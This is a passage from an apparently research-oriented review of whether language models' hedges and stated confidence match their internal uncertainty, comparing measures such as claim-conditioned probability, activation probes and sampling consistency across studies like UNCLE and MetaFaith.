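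*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing uncertainty about which kind of claim to make next and which words to use for it from token probabilities. The result is meant to reflect only uncertainty about which fact to state, since only that suggests the claim may be false.

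Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), looks at the most likely alternatives to each word, usually ten. A separate model judges whether each alternative would preserve the meaning of the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score for a word is

CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)].

Suppose a biography has reached "She studied" and the model gives "botany" a probability of 0.36, "plants" 0.09, "chemistry" 0.15 and "in" 0.40. The token entropy is about 1.8 bits, but some of that comes from "plants", which means nearly the same as "botany", and from "in", which would begin a claim about where she studied. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) leaves out "in" and counts "botany" and "plants" together, which gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The remaining doubt is about whether she studied botany or chemistry. The score for a whole claim is the product of the scores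 of its words, with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

The researchers tested claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on biographies of 100 famous people, each up to 256 tokens long, using probabilities from the model that wrote the text. For Vicuna 13B, CCP separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for token entropy. On 100 claims checked by hand, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69. Ignoring function words accounted for about 0.03 of CCP's performance. All the methods became less accurate as the researchers included more of the later sentences, perhaps because models begin with the best-known facts.

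In the HalluEntity tests, CCP's AUROC was no better than token entropy's. One reason may be that the probabilities came from another model. CCP removes alternatives that don't conflict with the claim, but this only helps if the remaining probabilities reflect the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. CCP also takes the preceding text as given. If the model has already written that Velling was a botanist, "botany" may get a high CCP merely because it fits.

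### Sampling and earlier commitments

Repeated sampling deals with differences in wording, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* compared probes trained to predict semantic entropy with probes trained to predict correctness, and found that only the correctness probes separated wrong answers from right ones. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions with confidence.

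With long text, researchers must also choose where each sample begins. A new biography may not mention the claim, while a continuation of the existing text tends to agree with what it already says, as in the example of Velling's age at university.

Continuations can also differ when the model has no doubt about the facts. After "She studied", one might name a subject and another a teacher. Both could be true, but semantic entropy would treat them as different meanings. Sampling from the existing text can therefore understate the model's uncertainty about claims that follow from earlier ones and overstate it where the model is free to choose the topic.

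### Detecting false entities in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of these measures in long text in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write answers of up to 2,048 tokens to prompts about specialist topics, notable people, research literature and court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which produced many errors to detect.

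Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

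The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained linear probes on activations near the end of each model. They also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable changes to the model's weights. They scored each entity by its highest-scoring token. They compared the probes with token entropy, perplexity (here, one divided by the probability of the chosen token) and semantic entropy. For semantic entropy in long answers, they kept the text before each entity and sampled ten short continuations. The table gives the AUROC on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, and on short TriviaQA answers.

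| Measure | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Short answers, 8B | Short answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe in the smaller model's short answers, but the probe did clearly better in long answers for both models. On medical questions kept out of training, the linear probes scored 0.86 and 0.87, while the other measures ranged from 0.60 to 0.67. LoRA probes also did best on three other models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact. However, with false alarms on 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probes for the two Llama models caught only about 70% of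 the hallucinated ones.

The drop between short and long answers is partly due to the test design. The TriviaQA set included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which removed the borderline cases that are hardest to classify. The long answers were not filtered this way.

The researchers also asked the models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. These self-evaluations had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Training the models on this task helped little. After running the LoRA probes on the same sentences, the researchers suggest that activations are a better basis for judging long text. This fits the distortion view, since the activations seem to contain information that the models did not use well when asked directly.

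### What a correctness probe learns

A probe trained on correctness will use anything that helps predict the labels. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if their search couldn't confirm it, even if it was true, so a probe could improve its score by learning which details are obscure.

The error rates suggest that this matters. Suppose that 30% of the entities are false and all of them are labelled correctly, while 15.8% of the true ones are wrongly flagged. Then only 73% of the entities labelled hallucinated are false. A detector that classified every entity correctly would get an AUROC of about 0.87 against these labels (0.73 plus half of the remaining 0.27). The linear probes came close to that figure and the LoRA probes exceeded it. A probe that scores higher than this detector must be predicting some of the labelling errors, but the real share of false entities is unknown,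 and a higher share would raise the detector's AUROC.

Probes also worked on text by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on each of their five models, then had each model read answers that the others had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The researchers infer that the probes mostly detect general features of factuality. When the text comes from another model, the probe can't be detecting the writer's internal uncertainty. It might be detecting the reading model's knowledge of the subject, or a feature of the text that tends to accompany errors, such as a very precise citation. The probe might be detecting the same things when a model reads its own answer.

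Probes capture more than the model's output confidence, at least on short questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two on the half of the items each model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of these confident answers were wrong, two types of probe beat output confidence at detecting errors by a median of 0.18 and 0.30 in AUROC. This is evidence that activations contain extra information about confident errors, but probe results alone don't show that the model uses that information when generating its wording.

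### Effects of layer and prompt wording

The result also depends on which layer a researcher probes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* used probes to predict whether sampled answers from five Qwen2.5 models would vary in meaning on factual and mathematical questions. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. On average, they became informative at about 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28% for mathematical ones.

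The early signal on factual questions may not be a self-evaluation, because a classifier given only the question's words usually did as well as the probes. On grade-school mathematics, the signal looks more like something the model computes. The word classifier's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63 there, while the probes did better in all four models with usable results and became informative only 30% to 60% of the way through the layers. On the hardest mathematics problems, however, the probes became informative within the first 15% of layers. The researchers also designed this detailed comparison after seeing the results of their planned five-layer test, which gave only marginal support for a difference between factual and mathematical questions.

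Changing the wording of the prompt affected stated confidence even more. The study used three response formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and passing decisions.

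Bunching at the top of the scale contributed to these low figures, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical scores were 90 or higher. But it doesn't explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions with such high scores. Under these rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that really had 90% confidence should never pass. The formats therefore aren't interchangeable measures of one underlying confidence, and a weak correlation between an internal signal and one of them might not hold for another.

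### Where doubt arises in a single generation

Most of these measures reduce uncertainty to one number. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to identify where in an answer uncertainty arises and what kind it is. The method does not require repeated answers or correctness labels.

One method sorts words that express doubt or certainty into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, it estimates which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce that word, using the average effect of changes in that layer on the final one. In each category, it subtracts the average direction for certainty words from the average for doubt words, then makes the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other. Comparing a token's activations with these directions gives one reading per category.

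In one example, Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The readings indicated missing information when the model stated that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and conflicting evidence when it weighed his love against his cruelty. These labels are plausible, but the method converts the readings into positive shares that add up to 1, so it assigns every token some mixture of the four kinds of uncertainty even if there is very little uncertainty. The benchmarks test a single combined score, not whether the four categories are right.

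That score multiplies the strength of the doubt directions at the end of the reasoning trace by the average token entropy over the trace. Braun and colleagues tested it on three reasoning models with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. It predicted wrong final answers with an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for token entropy, 0.678 for semantic entropy and 0.567 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

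Text length alone was a strong baseline, with an AUROC of 0.686, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Among outputs of similar length, its AUROC fell to about 0.52, while that of the combined score fell only to about 0.69. One method that reruns the model with small changes to its weights lost 9.4 points, which suggests that much of its success came from length. The combined score also did better than either of its parts in all three models, so token entropy and the doubt directions contain partly different information about correctness.

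The researchers built the doubt directions from words of doubt, so the directions could reflect either an evaluation of the answer or a learned tendency to write doubtfully. Adding them to the activations made models hesitate even on simple questions, but both explanations predict this, since each direction comes from words like those it makes more likely. The method can show where a model is disposed to express doubt, but not which explanation is correct.

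### A claim on which the measures disagree

Suppose a long biography says, "Her herbarium is now in Aarhus." The herbarium is really in Copenhagen, but the biography has already said that Velling spent her last years in Aarhus. Just before naming the city, the model gives "Aarhus" a probability of 0.38 and "Copenhagen" 0.02, and divides the rest equally between three words that would begin some other description. A researcher might then get these results:

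| Measure | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at "Aarhus" | 2.0 bits | Considerable uncertainty about the next word |
| CCP for "Aarhus" | 0.95 | Little doubt about the city, given the earlier text |
| Ten continuations of the sentence | All compatible with Aarhus | High confidence, given the earlier text |
| Twenty answers to a separate question about the herbarium | Nine name another city | Confidence of 0.55 |
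| Correctness probe | 0.20 | Probably false |

The sentence contains no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1.0. Supporters of the self-evaluation view could cite CCP and the continuations as evidence that the model was sure of the claim and reported this faithfully. On the distortion view, the probe and the separate question reveal doubt that the wording doesn't express. On the stylistic view, biographies normally state locations flatly, so the model would have written the same sentence whatever the measures showed. Deciding between these views requires checking how the wording changes across many claims as one measure varies and the others stay roughly the same.

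The measures also suit different purposes. Sampling twenty answers to a separate question helps a reader check whether the model would give the same location without the earlier mention of Aarhus. But the model has no access to those answers as it writes, so a hedge can depend only on what is present in that one run, such as activations that predict how much other answers would vary. Activations and token probabilities at the point of the hedge are therefore closer to its possible cause, though they are harder to interpret.

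### How much of the gap could be measurement error

Part of any measured gap between words and internal confidence comes from using a limited number of samples. Suppose a model's true sampling consistency for a claim is 0.5 and its wording conveys exactly 0.5. The measured consistency will still differ from the wording by an average of about 0.09 with twenty samples and 0.12 with ten. This error shrinks towards zero as the true consistency approaches 0 or 1.

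Scoring rules can add much larger errors. Liu and colleagues give a sentence a confidence of 0.5 if no other answer addresses it. If a third of the sentences in a biography received this score, but the model was certain of them and stated them without hedging, the rule alone would add about 0.17 to the average gap.

Random errors also weaken correlations. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by each measure's correlation with the quantity it is meant to capture. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.63 between their automatic judge of decisiveness and human ratings on longer texts. Suppose the internal measure correlates at 0.8 with the model's real uncertainty. Even a perfect relationship between wording and uncertainty would then appear as a correlation of about 0.50, and an observed correlation of 0.30 would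 correspond to a true one of about 0.60. The 0.8 is an assumption, because no one has directly measured the model's real uncertainty.

How researchers combine their data can matter just as much. In the measurement-validity study, raw stated confidence and the probes' estimates correlated at only 0.086 across all the test questions. After the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. Most of that rise came from differences in difficulty between the sets, so the higher figure doesn't show that the two measures agreed about individual questions. When the researchers sorted cases into high and low confidence at a cutoff of 0.5, the model seemed to hedge too much in 90 cases and seemed too certain in only 9. Without the cutoff, the average difference between calibrated stated confidence and sampling consistency was close to zero.

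Errors can also hide a gap between stated confidence and internal uncertainty. When sampled continuations repeat a mistaken assumption from earlier in the text, unhedged wording looks more faithful to the model's uncertainty than it would if the researcher asked about the claim separately. A falsehood that the model repeats across samples has a similar effect on any measure based on sampling.

Measurement error could therefore explain small gaps in long answers, and perhaps half of a weak correlation. It explains the mismatch in requested scores less convincingly, because no judge has to interpret the wording. Differences between prompt formats are part of the gap, not only noise to correct for, if a small change in the request would have produced a different answer, because a user sees only one version of the model's stated confidence.

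## Whether hedges in long factual answers fall on the uncertain claims

The only hedge in the invented biography of Ida Velling was on the wrong claim. Researchers have mostly tested hedging in answers of a sentence or two, so it is hard to tell whether real long answers share this fault. The main test on long answers compares hedges with the facts, not with the model's internal uncertainty.

### Scores between 0.5 and 0.7

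In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in one sentence, and the researchers compared how decisive that answer was with how consistent it was with 20 further samples. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their samples disagreed. Their scores on cMFG, which measures how well decisiveness matches consistency, were between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 a model would get by always sounding certain.

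Telling the models to hedge when uncertain had mixed effects. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study, but only 0.53 when the prompt also included four worked examples. GPT-4 improved with the examples, from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in two of the best settings, decisiveness was only weakly related to consistency, so the models hedged some answers they would have repeated and flatly stated others they would have contradicted.

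*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona et al., 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with outputs of up to 250 tokens. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families. Without special instructions, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. These higher scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the prompts by their scores on the same questions.

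Some of the lowest scores are probably artifacts of the metric. Two models scored 0.00 on one dataset, which is possible only if many of the ten confidence bins were empty. So the averages below 0.5 are not good evidence that those models did worse than they would have by always sounding certain.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They named no models and reported no new measurements. The range matches the results of the two earlier studies, whose models date from 2023 to early 2025, so it is little evidence of how GPT-5 or later models score.

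They take these scores to mean that wording is weakly aligned with internal confidence, but constant moderate hedging can score just as well, and so can random hedging. The 2024 paper gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is right for a model that chooses at random between complete certainty and complete doubt. If decisiveness can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, its average distance from an evenly spread confidence is one third, and the score is 0.67. A model that words a random 40% of its answers at 0.5 and the rest at 1.0 scores

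0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Most of the improvement from prompting could therefore come from models hedging more often, without hedging the right answers.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets and prompts. Only two models showed a clear positive relationship, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and a version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on sample answers (0.40). Neither had gone through preference training. The chatbot version of the same Llama model scored −0.09, and the Tulu model scored −0.08 after its first round of preference training. This fits the view that preference training weakens the link between wording and confidence, but the base version of Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.14. Averages over whole datasets also can't show whether a model hedges the answers it is less confident in within each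 dataset.

Noise from the judges that score decisiveness may also explain some of the weak relationship in the earlier results. On 300 hedged answers, the 2024 study's scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for the *MetaFaith* method.

### Hedging instead of declining to answer

Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that faithful hedging would let models avoid giving up many correct answers to reduce errors. They simulate a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. If the model declines the questions where its confidence is lowest until wrong answers make up only 5% of the total, it also loses 52% of its correct answers, leaving 36 per 100 questions instead of 75. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%.

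If the model hedged those answers instead, the reader would keep the information along with a warning. The model would still make errors with full confidence, which the researchers call "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix.

Their argument concerns short factual questions and sets long answers aside. In a long answer, the same weak signal that makes a model decline questions it would have answered correctly would also put hedges on many true claims. With the simulated model's error rate and the same cutoff, a biography of thirty claims would hedge about twelve true claims and six false ones, and would state one or two false claims without a hedge. A reader could still use the biography, but most of its hedges would seem misplaced to anyone who judged them by accuracy, even though every one reflected real uncertainty.

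### The same facts in long and short answers

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares hedging in long and short answers about the same facts. The researchers used the Wikidata database to write roughly 4,000 questions that call for long answers, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the facts to cover. An answer about *The Godfather*, for example, has to include its director, cast, release date and several other details. The model has to address every listed fact, whereas in an open-ended answer it could leave out the doubtful ones. The researchers also wrote a short question with a reference answer for each fact, over 20,000 in all.

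To decide what a model knew, the researchers asked it each short question five times with random sampling. They counted a fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong, and as known otherwise. The model then answered the long and short questions without random sampling, with instructions to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o classified the model's answer on each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

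Two of the study's five metrics concern hedging directly:

UUR = hedged unknown facts / all unknown facts

UA = hedged unknown facts / all hedged facts.

KCR is the share of known facts that the model states correctly. EA is the share of all facts that the model either states correctly when known or hedges when unknown. The fifth metric, factual accuracy, covers only the facts stated without hedging.

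In long answers, the ten models hedged between 0.79% (Llama 3 70B) and 6.00% (GPT-4) of the facts they didn't know. The rates for short answers were just as low, between 0.54% and 5.41%, although eight of the models hedged slightly more in short answers than in long ones. Length therefore can't be the main reason for the missing hedges. The models also correctly stated 79% to 96% of the facts they knew in their long answers, so they could generally follow the format.

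The ten models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early DeepSeek chatbot, and open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. All date from 2023 or 2024, and no one seems to have published a rerun on newer models.

### Whether the few hedges were selective

A model that rarely hedges might still choose the right facts when it does. UA alone can't show this, because a model that hedged at random would have a UA equal to its share of unknown facts. That share, u, follows from the other metrics:

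u = (KCR − EA) / (KCR − UUR).

The rate at which the model hedged known facts is then

h = UUR × [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 − UA) / UA].

The table applies these formulas to the long answers. It omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek because their published results imply different values of u for long and short answers, although the facts were the same.

| Model | Share of facts unknown | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts hedged |
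|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

GPT-4 hedged the most, but it hedged known facts slightly more often than unknown ones. The other models tended to hedge unknown facts more often than known ones. In each of the three open families, the larger model was more selective. Llama 3 70B was about twice as likely to hedge a fact it didn't know as one it did, but that ratio is based on only about a hundred hedges.

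Tests that instruct a model to hedge may also understate how well it can do so. When Yang and colleagues added ten worked examples to the prompt, Llama 3 8B hedged 12.5% of unknown facts in long answers and, by the same calculation, about 4.4% of known ones. The examples made its hedging more frequent and more selective. In short answers, similar examples led it to hedge 86% of unknown facts but also about 77% of known ones, which would be of little use to a reader. Training on long answers raised the long-answer rate for unknown facts much further.

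### Unknown facts about which a model has no doubt

UNCLE labels a fact "unknown" if the model got it wrong five times, whether or not the model was uncertain. A model that learned the same wrong birth year for Velling from all its sources will repeat it five times, and stating that year without a hedge counts as a failure even though the model had no doubt to express. A model that gave five different wrong years would get the same label, but in that case omitting the hedge would be unfaithful to its uncertainty.

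The "known" label has the opposite weakness. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one of five right. UNCLE would usually label that fact as known and count a hedge on it as a mistake, even though the model is very unsure. Both problems tend to narrow the gap between the two hedge rates in the table, so the models' hedges may track their internal uncertainty better than the table suggests.

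The labels also depend on how the researchers phrase the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tries several phrasings of each question before classifying an error as one the model can't correct, and warns that further phrasings could change the classification. UNCLE repeats a single phrasing, so the model may be able to recall some of the facts labeled unknown if asked differently.

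Confident errors are unlikely to explain hedge rates as low as 1% to 6%, though. *IUQ* (2026) tests ways of estimating uncertainty from five long answers to the same prompt. One existing method separated correct claims from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 on biographies and 0.73 on LongFact, across GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 3 families. If the models repeated nearly all their errors in every answer, the method would not separate the claims this well. The models and questions differ from those in UNCLE, but the results suggest that the models there were also uncertain about many of their unhedged errors.

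The five short answers that Yang and colleagues collected for each fact could test this directly. If a model hedged more often when its wrong answers disagreed with each other than when they were identical, its wording would depend on something related to internal uncertainty, even if it rarely hedged. If the two rates were equal, its wording would not reflect its uncertainty. That result would fit both the stylistic view and a version of the distortion view in which almost none of the uncertainty signal reaches the wording.

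### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

These studies judge hedges by how people would read them, or by whether the model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan instead ask whether each model is consistent in its own use of each phrase. They computed the internal confidence of each marker, such as "likely", by averaging the sampling consistency of the sentences that contain it, and they counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt asked for at most three sentences, and answers were capped at 256 tokens, or 512 for models whose reasoning could not be switched off.

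They then used each marker's average to predict the consistency of new sentences containing it. The first two numerical columns below give the average error of those predictions, and the third gives the spread of the marker averages within a task, divided by their mean.

| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Spread between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
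| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Suppose that in GPT-5's answers to science questions, sentences containing "likely" have an average consistency of 0.85. If "likely" behaves like the average marker, this figure will be off by about 0.11 for a new sentence on the same task and about 0.26 for one on a different task. A reader who learned what "likely" means in the model's science answers could be badly misled by it in another subject.

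Low errors don't prove that a marker has a stable meaning either. If nearly all of a model's sentences have a consistency around 0.9, any marker will predict their consistency well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, but its markers also differed very little from one another.

A word inserted at random would also produce some of these results. The word's internal confidence would equal the average consistency of all the sentences in a task, so it would be higher on tasks that the model found easy. Liu and Cohan found that marker averages rose with accuracy across datasets, with a correlation of at least 0.60 in eight of the 13 models. A hedge that meant "less sure than usual for this subject" could behave the same way, so this result can't show that the choice of words is arbitrary.

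In most models, whether a sentence is hedged seems more informative about the internal signal than whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly". Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across tasks, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers removed unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed in Qwen3-1.7B.

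The prompt may have weakened even that distinction. It included an instruction to hedge precisely, but also the instruction "Provide only your hedged answer", which could lead a model to add a hedge even when its internal confidence was high. This might explain why the largest mismatches with human interpretation involved phrases that the models used at high internal confidence.

Liu and Cohan also tested a prompt from *MetaFaith* that tells a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. In *MetaFaith*, such prompts improved cMFG by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. But in all four models Liu and Cohan tested, the prompt made the hedges harder to tell apart by internal confidence. The spread between markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general shift towards moderate hedging could cause both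 effects.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence in seven languages

Readers can also take a hedge to mean something different from what the model's usage implies. Terranova and colleagues measured internal, stated and perceived confidence separately, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. For internal confidence, they used the probability of the chosen option and the agreement among ten samples. For stated confidence, they used percentages that the models gave on request and hedges, which they converted to numbers using ranges that native speakers had assigned to similar phrases.

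The option probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, then hedges, then requested percentages. Some stated confidence values were below 25%. Each question had four options, so the most probable one must have had a probability of at least 25%, and these values can't be direct reports of the model's confidence in its preferred option.

Asking for a hedge also made the option probabilities, the measure of internal confidence, less well calibrated. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 with the plain prompt and 0.28 when the model gave a hedge with its option after a prompt containing worked examples. Researchers who measure internal confidence under one prompt and wording under another may therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for the model's failure to express its confidence.

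Post-training made the internal measures of confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, while hedges and percentages became better calibrated. The researchers attribute this improvement partly to chatbots being better at following formatting instructions. It complicates a simple version of the stylistic view, in which post-training only makes wording less reliable.

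Perceived confidence varied with the language. Italian annotators rated the hedges between 0.47 and 0.69 on average, and Japanese annotators between 0.34 and 0.60. GPT-5 mini wrote the hedged answers for the same four levels of certainty in each language, but the phrases varied, so the difference may come from the wording as well as the readers. Either way, using one table to convert hedges into confidence scores in every language would make the same model look more faithful in one language than in another.

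The study compares each measure of confidence mainly with correctness, so it can show that hedges are less well calibrated than option probabilities, but not whether a model's hedges depend on those probabilities. This ranking may also not hold for long answers. When the researchers had mid-sized chatbots answer without options, hedges had a slightly lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.49 against 0.54), though both were very poorly calibrated.

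### Doubt about a subject and doubt about a claim

A model may hedge uncertain claims more often than firm ones only because it hedges more when the subject is obscure. Suppose it writes 20 claims about Charles Darwin and is sure of them all, then writes 20 about the obscure Ida Velling and is unsure of half. It hedges none of the Darwin claims and ten of the Velling claims, chosen at random. On average, five of those hedges fall on doubtful claims and five on firm ones. Across both biographies, the model has hedged 50% of its doubtful claims but only 17% of its firm ones, so it seems able to tell them apart. Within the Velling biography, however, the two rates are equal, so the hedges don't help a reader decide which claims to check.

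UNCLE's metrics combine facts from many subjects, so the open models' modest selectivity could come from hedging more on rare subjects. Yona and colleagues raise the same concern in their 2026 paper, warning that a model may learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare, rather than in response to its own uncertainty. Comparing facts within each answer would largely rule out this explanation, and UNCLE allows this because every answer covers several facts about one subject.

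Models may also recognize that a subject is difficult without being able to tell which of their claims about it are wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long outputs with a single correct answer, such as the product of two matrices. Confidence scores often failed to separate correct from incorrect matrix entries, though they worked better for whole rows. The paper also distinguishes confidence rankings that combine all outputs from rankings within one output, because a model can do well on the first by recognizing hard problems.

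If factual prose resembles matrix products in this respect, a misplaced hedge may reflect the model's lack of self-knowledge more than learned style. But recalling facts is very different from multiplying matrices, and Obeso and colleagues' linear probes separated supported from unsupported names and dates in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers with an AUROC of 0.87. That figure also combines many answers, so some of the information the probes detected may concern the subject as a whole rather than the particular name or date.

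Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing claims of one type, such as dates, within a single biography. They would measure how consistently the model answers when asked about each claim separately, then train a probe to predict that consistency. If the probe could identify the doubtful dates but the hedges fell elsewhere, the model would have information about its uncertainty that its wording did not reflect. If the probe also failed, the model might have no usable signal for individual dates, in which case training it to phrase doubt better would not be enough to fix the hedges.

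## Whether words of doubt in reasoning traces track internal confidence

Long factual answers rarely contain hedges, but reasoning traces contain many. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted an average of 77 uses of "Wait" per response in a public set of 800 traces. A trace about Ida Velling might read: "She entered university in 1890, so she was nineteen. Wait, was she born in 1871? Maybe it was 1873." The model may write this because its confidence in the birth year is low. It may also have learned to write such remarks regardless of its confidence, because they are common in traces or because pausing to check tends to improve answers.

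### Decisiveness and confidence at each step

Gani and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step in a trace was, then compared the ratings with their three estimates of the reasoning model's confidence in that step: DeepConf, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) and the share of sampled continuations that agree with the step.

The study covers seven models and five question sets: competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and reasoning about short stories (MuSR). Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, answered all five, with 756 to 1,000 questions in each set. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small Qwen model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

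Across individual steps, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with the sampling estimate. When scores were averaged over whole traces, the correlation rose to 0.631 for DeepConf but fell to 0.104 for sampling. Wording is therefore somewhat related to each estimate, but its correlation with DeepConf may be partly circular, because the doubt words themselves can lower DeepConf.

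Kim and colleagues found that "Wait" and "Alternatively" had lower probabilities and higher entropy than other tokens, at least in the models that learned most from the 800 traces. DeepConf includes these tokens when it averages the negative log probabilities of the five most likely options over a step. Gani and colleagues then divide the average by 8 and cap the result at 1. Suppose each token in an eight-token step scores 8, which gives a confidence of 1.0. If the step instead began with two extra doubt words, and the model split its probability evenly between five options at each, those words would each score −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The average would fall to 6.7 and the confidence to 0.84, even though the claim in the step and the model's probabilities for it had not changed.

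The order of the three correlations fits this explanation. RCC also uses token probabilities, but it leaves some out and mixes in confidence from earlier steps, which reduces the effect of a single word. The sampling estimate depends on whether continuations agree with the step, so exact wording affects it least. Recomputing DeepConf without the doubt words would test the explanation, but the study didn't do this.

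The low correlation for sampling has other possible causes. A language model with only 1.5 billion parameters judged whether the continuations agreed, and ten samples give a noisy estimate. The continuations can also agree because the reasoning is simple. On one MuSR question, QwQ-32B wrote three steps, reached the wrong answer and got a sampling confidence of 1.0, while DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps, reached the right answer and got 0.535.

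### More doubt after reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chatbots with versions that other researchers had trained on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million DeepSeek-R1 traces about mathematics and science. The table gives values before and after this training.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Median tokens |
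|---|---|---|---|---|
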